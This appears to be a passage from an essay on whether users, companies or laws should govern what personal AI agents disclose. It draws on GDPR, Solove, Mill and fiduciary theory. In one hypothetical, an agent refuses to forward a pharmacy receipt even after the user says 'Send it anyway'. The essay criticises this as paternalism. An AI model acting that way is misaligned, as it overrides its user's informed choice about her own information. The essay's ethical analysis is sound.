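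Regulators have so far given private users little help. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* in February 2026. The guide leaves out agents in the home but notes that they may also raise legal issues.

The exemption determines only what the law requires of Ruth, so even where it clearly applies, she could still betray Nadia's confidence.

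### Consequences the user can't foresee

When information is about Ruth alone, she usually bears the consequences. This is a good reason to let her decide, because people who would be harmed by a mistake have reason to avoid it. But she can consider a harm only if she knows about it.

Solove developed this objection in a 2013 article on privacy self-management, his term for giving people notices and choices and leaving the rest to them. He argues that even perfectly rational people who read every notice would struggle, because there are too many companies to keep track of and the harm often comes from combining data they gave away years apart.

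A personal agent could reduce some of these problems, since it can read every notice and remember what its user has already disclosed. But if it also recommends what to choose, Ruth depends on it for both the facts and the advice, and her consent is only as well informed as the agent's explanation.

Solove argues that consent often fails to give people meaningful control, but that a law overriding their consent takes away even more of their control. He doesn't conclude that somebody else should choose for them.

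### Children and people under someone else's control

Children bear the consequences of disclosures they can't yet judge. When an online service relies on consent, the GDPR lets children consent for themselves from the age of 16, and member states may lower this to 13. Below the age that applies, a parent decides.

Parents hold this authority for the child's sake, which limits it. A father may stop his ten-year-old from telling a stranger where she goes to school. That doesn't entitle him to read everything his fifteen-year-old has asked an agent about sexuality, even if he pays for the account. As children get older, parents should have less of a say.

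Adults can also depend on someone else to pay. Petronio and Child describe a study of young women who had health insurance through their parents. The women understood that their parents, as policyholders, had some right to information about their care, but feared their parents would learn that they had used stigmatized services. Some delayed care, lied, or paid for covered treatment themselves. An agent shared by such a family could have the same effect if it treated the account holder as the only user.

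An agent may also misidentify who made a choice. Suppose a violent man sets up his wife's agent and turns on location sharing with himself. The settings record her permission, but she never freely gave it. She may not be able to turn sharing off safely, because he would notice. Respecting her authority would require giving her a private way to change the setting, and perhaps a believable reason why her location has stopped updating.

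### Decisions that can't be undone

Ruth can change her agent's instructions at any time, but she often can't undo what it has already done. This can be true even within one company's products. Grantham-Philips reports that users can turn off memory sharing between ChatGPT and OpenAI's dots, but that this doesn't automatically delete what the agent has already received.

People change their minds over longer periods too. For *From Fragmentation to Integration*, Xu and Li (2026) interviewed 12 Americans about managing privacy across apps. One had joined social media at 13 and posted freely, but later hid some of the posts. Another wanted companies to delete people's information after a set time.

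The third premise therefore supports Ruth's authority over her agent's memory better than her authority over disclosures to others. But nobody else could undo a disclosure either. Its permanence is a reason for Ruth to take longer to decide, or for the agent to confirm the decision with her, but it doesn't give the company a better claim to decide.

### Protection and paternalism

John Stuart Mill gave the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky and he knows it, the decision is his.

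An agent can apply the same distinction. Suppose Ruth asks it to forward the pharmacy receipt with her expenses, and it notices that the receipt lists folic acid. If it explains what a colleague could conclude before sending it, it protects her from a consequence she probably hadn't seen. If she answers "Send it anyway" and the agent still refuses for her own good, that is paternalism, because it overrides an informed, free choice that mainly concerns her. Refusing to reveal Nadia's secret isn't paternalism towards Ruth, because it protects someone else.

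The best argument for sometimes overriding even an informed choice is that a person's future self may have to live with it for decades. A nineteen-year-old who publishes his psychiatric records may understand the risks as well as anyone his age can, and still make it harder for himself to find work at forty. Similarly, we accept seat belt laws because they prevent severe and permanent harm and restrict freedom only slightly.

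Individual disclosures can also put pressure on other people to disclose. If every healthy applicant lets an agent show their medical records to an insurer, the insurer will assume that those who refuse are ill. Limiting such disclosures protects the people who would rather not share. Article 9 of the GDPR allows such limits by letting member states decide that consent is not enough to lift the ban on processing sensitive data.

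But people often disclose sensitive facts because they gain something from it. Petronio and Child describe undocumented young people who revealed their immigration status to get support, and who found acceptance among others in the same situation. They also describe a study in which rules such as "keep it behind closed doors" shaped how people felt they should talk about miscarriage. An agent that enforced those rules to protect a user could cut her off from help and make her loss seem shameful. It might do this to many people at once without most of them knowing.

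The case against paternalism seems stronger for an agent, because an agent can nearly always warn its user first. The arguments for overriding people work better for laws, especially laws that restrict whoever receives the information. If a law bars insurers from requesting or using certain records, the nineteen-year-old can still talk about his illness and has less to fear from doing so.

### The company's claim to decide

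A company that runs a personal agent can make a serious case for deciding some of these questions itself. It sees how disclosures go wrong across millions of people, and it may know about a new scam before any user does. Regulators also expect it to take responsibility. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, writes in *Tech futures agentic AI* that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop or deploy. It also thinks leaving governance to end users won't always work, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*.

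These are good reasons for the company to block scams and set careful defaults, but they don't entitle it to overrule Ruth about her own pregnancy, for the same reason that the model's accuracy didn't. However accurate its model is, a company that profits from users' data also has a conflict of interest, because it benefits whenever it judges that a user wouldn't mind. Van Mil and Quintais point out, for example, that data from Google Assistant helps Google sell more services and devices and improve its targeted advertising.

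Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed dealing with this conflict by treating such companies as information fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must act in another person's interests. Balkin argues that online companies resemble these professionals because people depend on them, can't easily check what they do, and give them sensitive information after being encouraged to trust them. The companies would owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. They could still make money from data, but not by using it against the people who supplied it.

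Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the idea in a 2019 article, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. They make three main objections:

- Directors of American companies already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. A duty of loyalty to users would often conflict with these.
- A doctor's interests only occasionally conflict with a patient's, but a company that lives on targeted advertising has a conflict built into its business. It earns more when people spend more time on its service and reveal more.
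- The proposal could make the dominant companies look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from reducing their power, for example through competition law.

Balkin replied that company law already requires directors to obey the law, so legal duties to users would limit what directors may do for shareholders. He also supports competition law alongside fiduciary duties. His reply is fairly convincing on the point about directors, since companies already have to follow safety and employment laws that reduce their profits. It is weaker on the objection about advertising, because almost all ordinary uses of data serve the advertiser, and a court would have to decide which of them are disloyal.

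Personal agents may suit Balkin's proposal better than social networks do. An agent acts for its user, much as a lawyer does, and a company that charges a subscription has less need to sell her attention. But a subscription doesn't remove the company's conflict of interest, because the more the agent stores about its user, the harder it is for her to leave.

Even a loyal fiduciary wouldn't have the right to make the final decision. A doctor must act in a patient's interests but may not operate on a competent adult who refuses. Fiduciary duties would limit how a company uses its judgment, and Ruth could still overrule it.

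### Whether trust hands over authority

Ruth could also choose to give her agent more authority, and some people seem willing to. In the second part of their study, presented at the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, Xu and Li surveyed 116 Americans about nine imagined AI tools for managing privacy. Each participant saw storyboards of three tools, then rated and ranked them.

The three most popular tools all deal with information that people have already shared:

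| Tool | What it does | What the user still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Identity Manager | Finds public account information and suggests how to become harder to identify | Whether to approve key steps |
| Dynamic Privacy Preference Agent | Adjusts old posts and data when the user's preferences change | The preferences, at regular check-ins |
| History Sweeper | Deletes what the user has typed into apps | How often to delete it |

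In their written answers, some participants expected such tools to be more accurate than themselves. One thought a tool for managing posts would "minimize human errors", and another thought it would avoid sharing something with the wrong network. Xu and Li conclude that users trusted the AI's accuracy more than their own efforts. But the participants were judging drawings in which the tools worked, and Xu and Li don't report how many held this view.

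The researchers classify two of these tools as fully autonomous, but even those carry out the user's wishes. The participants mostly wanted to be rid of work such as deleting hundreds of old posts by hand, which is different from wanting an agent to decide what they should consider private.

Others wanted to keep more control. One participant wanted to choose what a redaction tool censors, and another thought a tool with full control of their posts would have too much power. A third insisted that such a tool be independent of any company and have no agenda "beyond maximizing privacy". This person might accept an agent's judgment, but not if the agent were run by a business that profits from the data.

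Deciding to authorize an agent to act is separate from believing that it is accurate, and people can do either without the other. A patient may trust a surgeon completely and still refuse an operation. If Ruth tells her agent to use its own judgment about her appointments, that permission covers only her appointments and lasts only until she changes her mind. It doesn't allow the agent to reveal Nadia's news, because Ruth doesn't have the authority to permit that.

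Ruth's permission also counts for less if she gave it because she overestimated the agent. Xu and Li warn that current models still have trouble with the subtle judgments about relationships that several of the popular tools would need. A company that knows how often its agent misjudges such cases should tell Ruth before asking her to rely on the agent.
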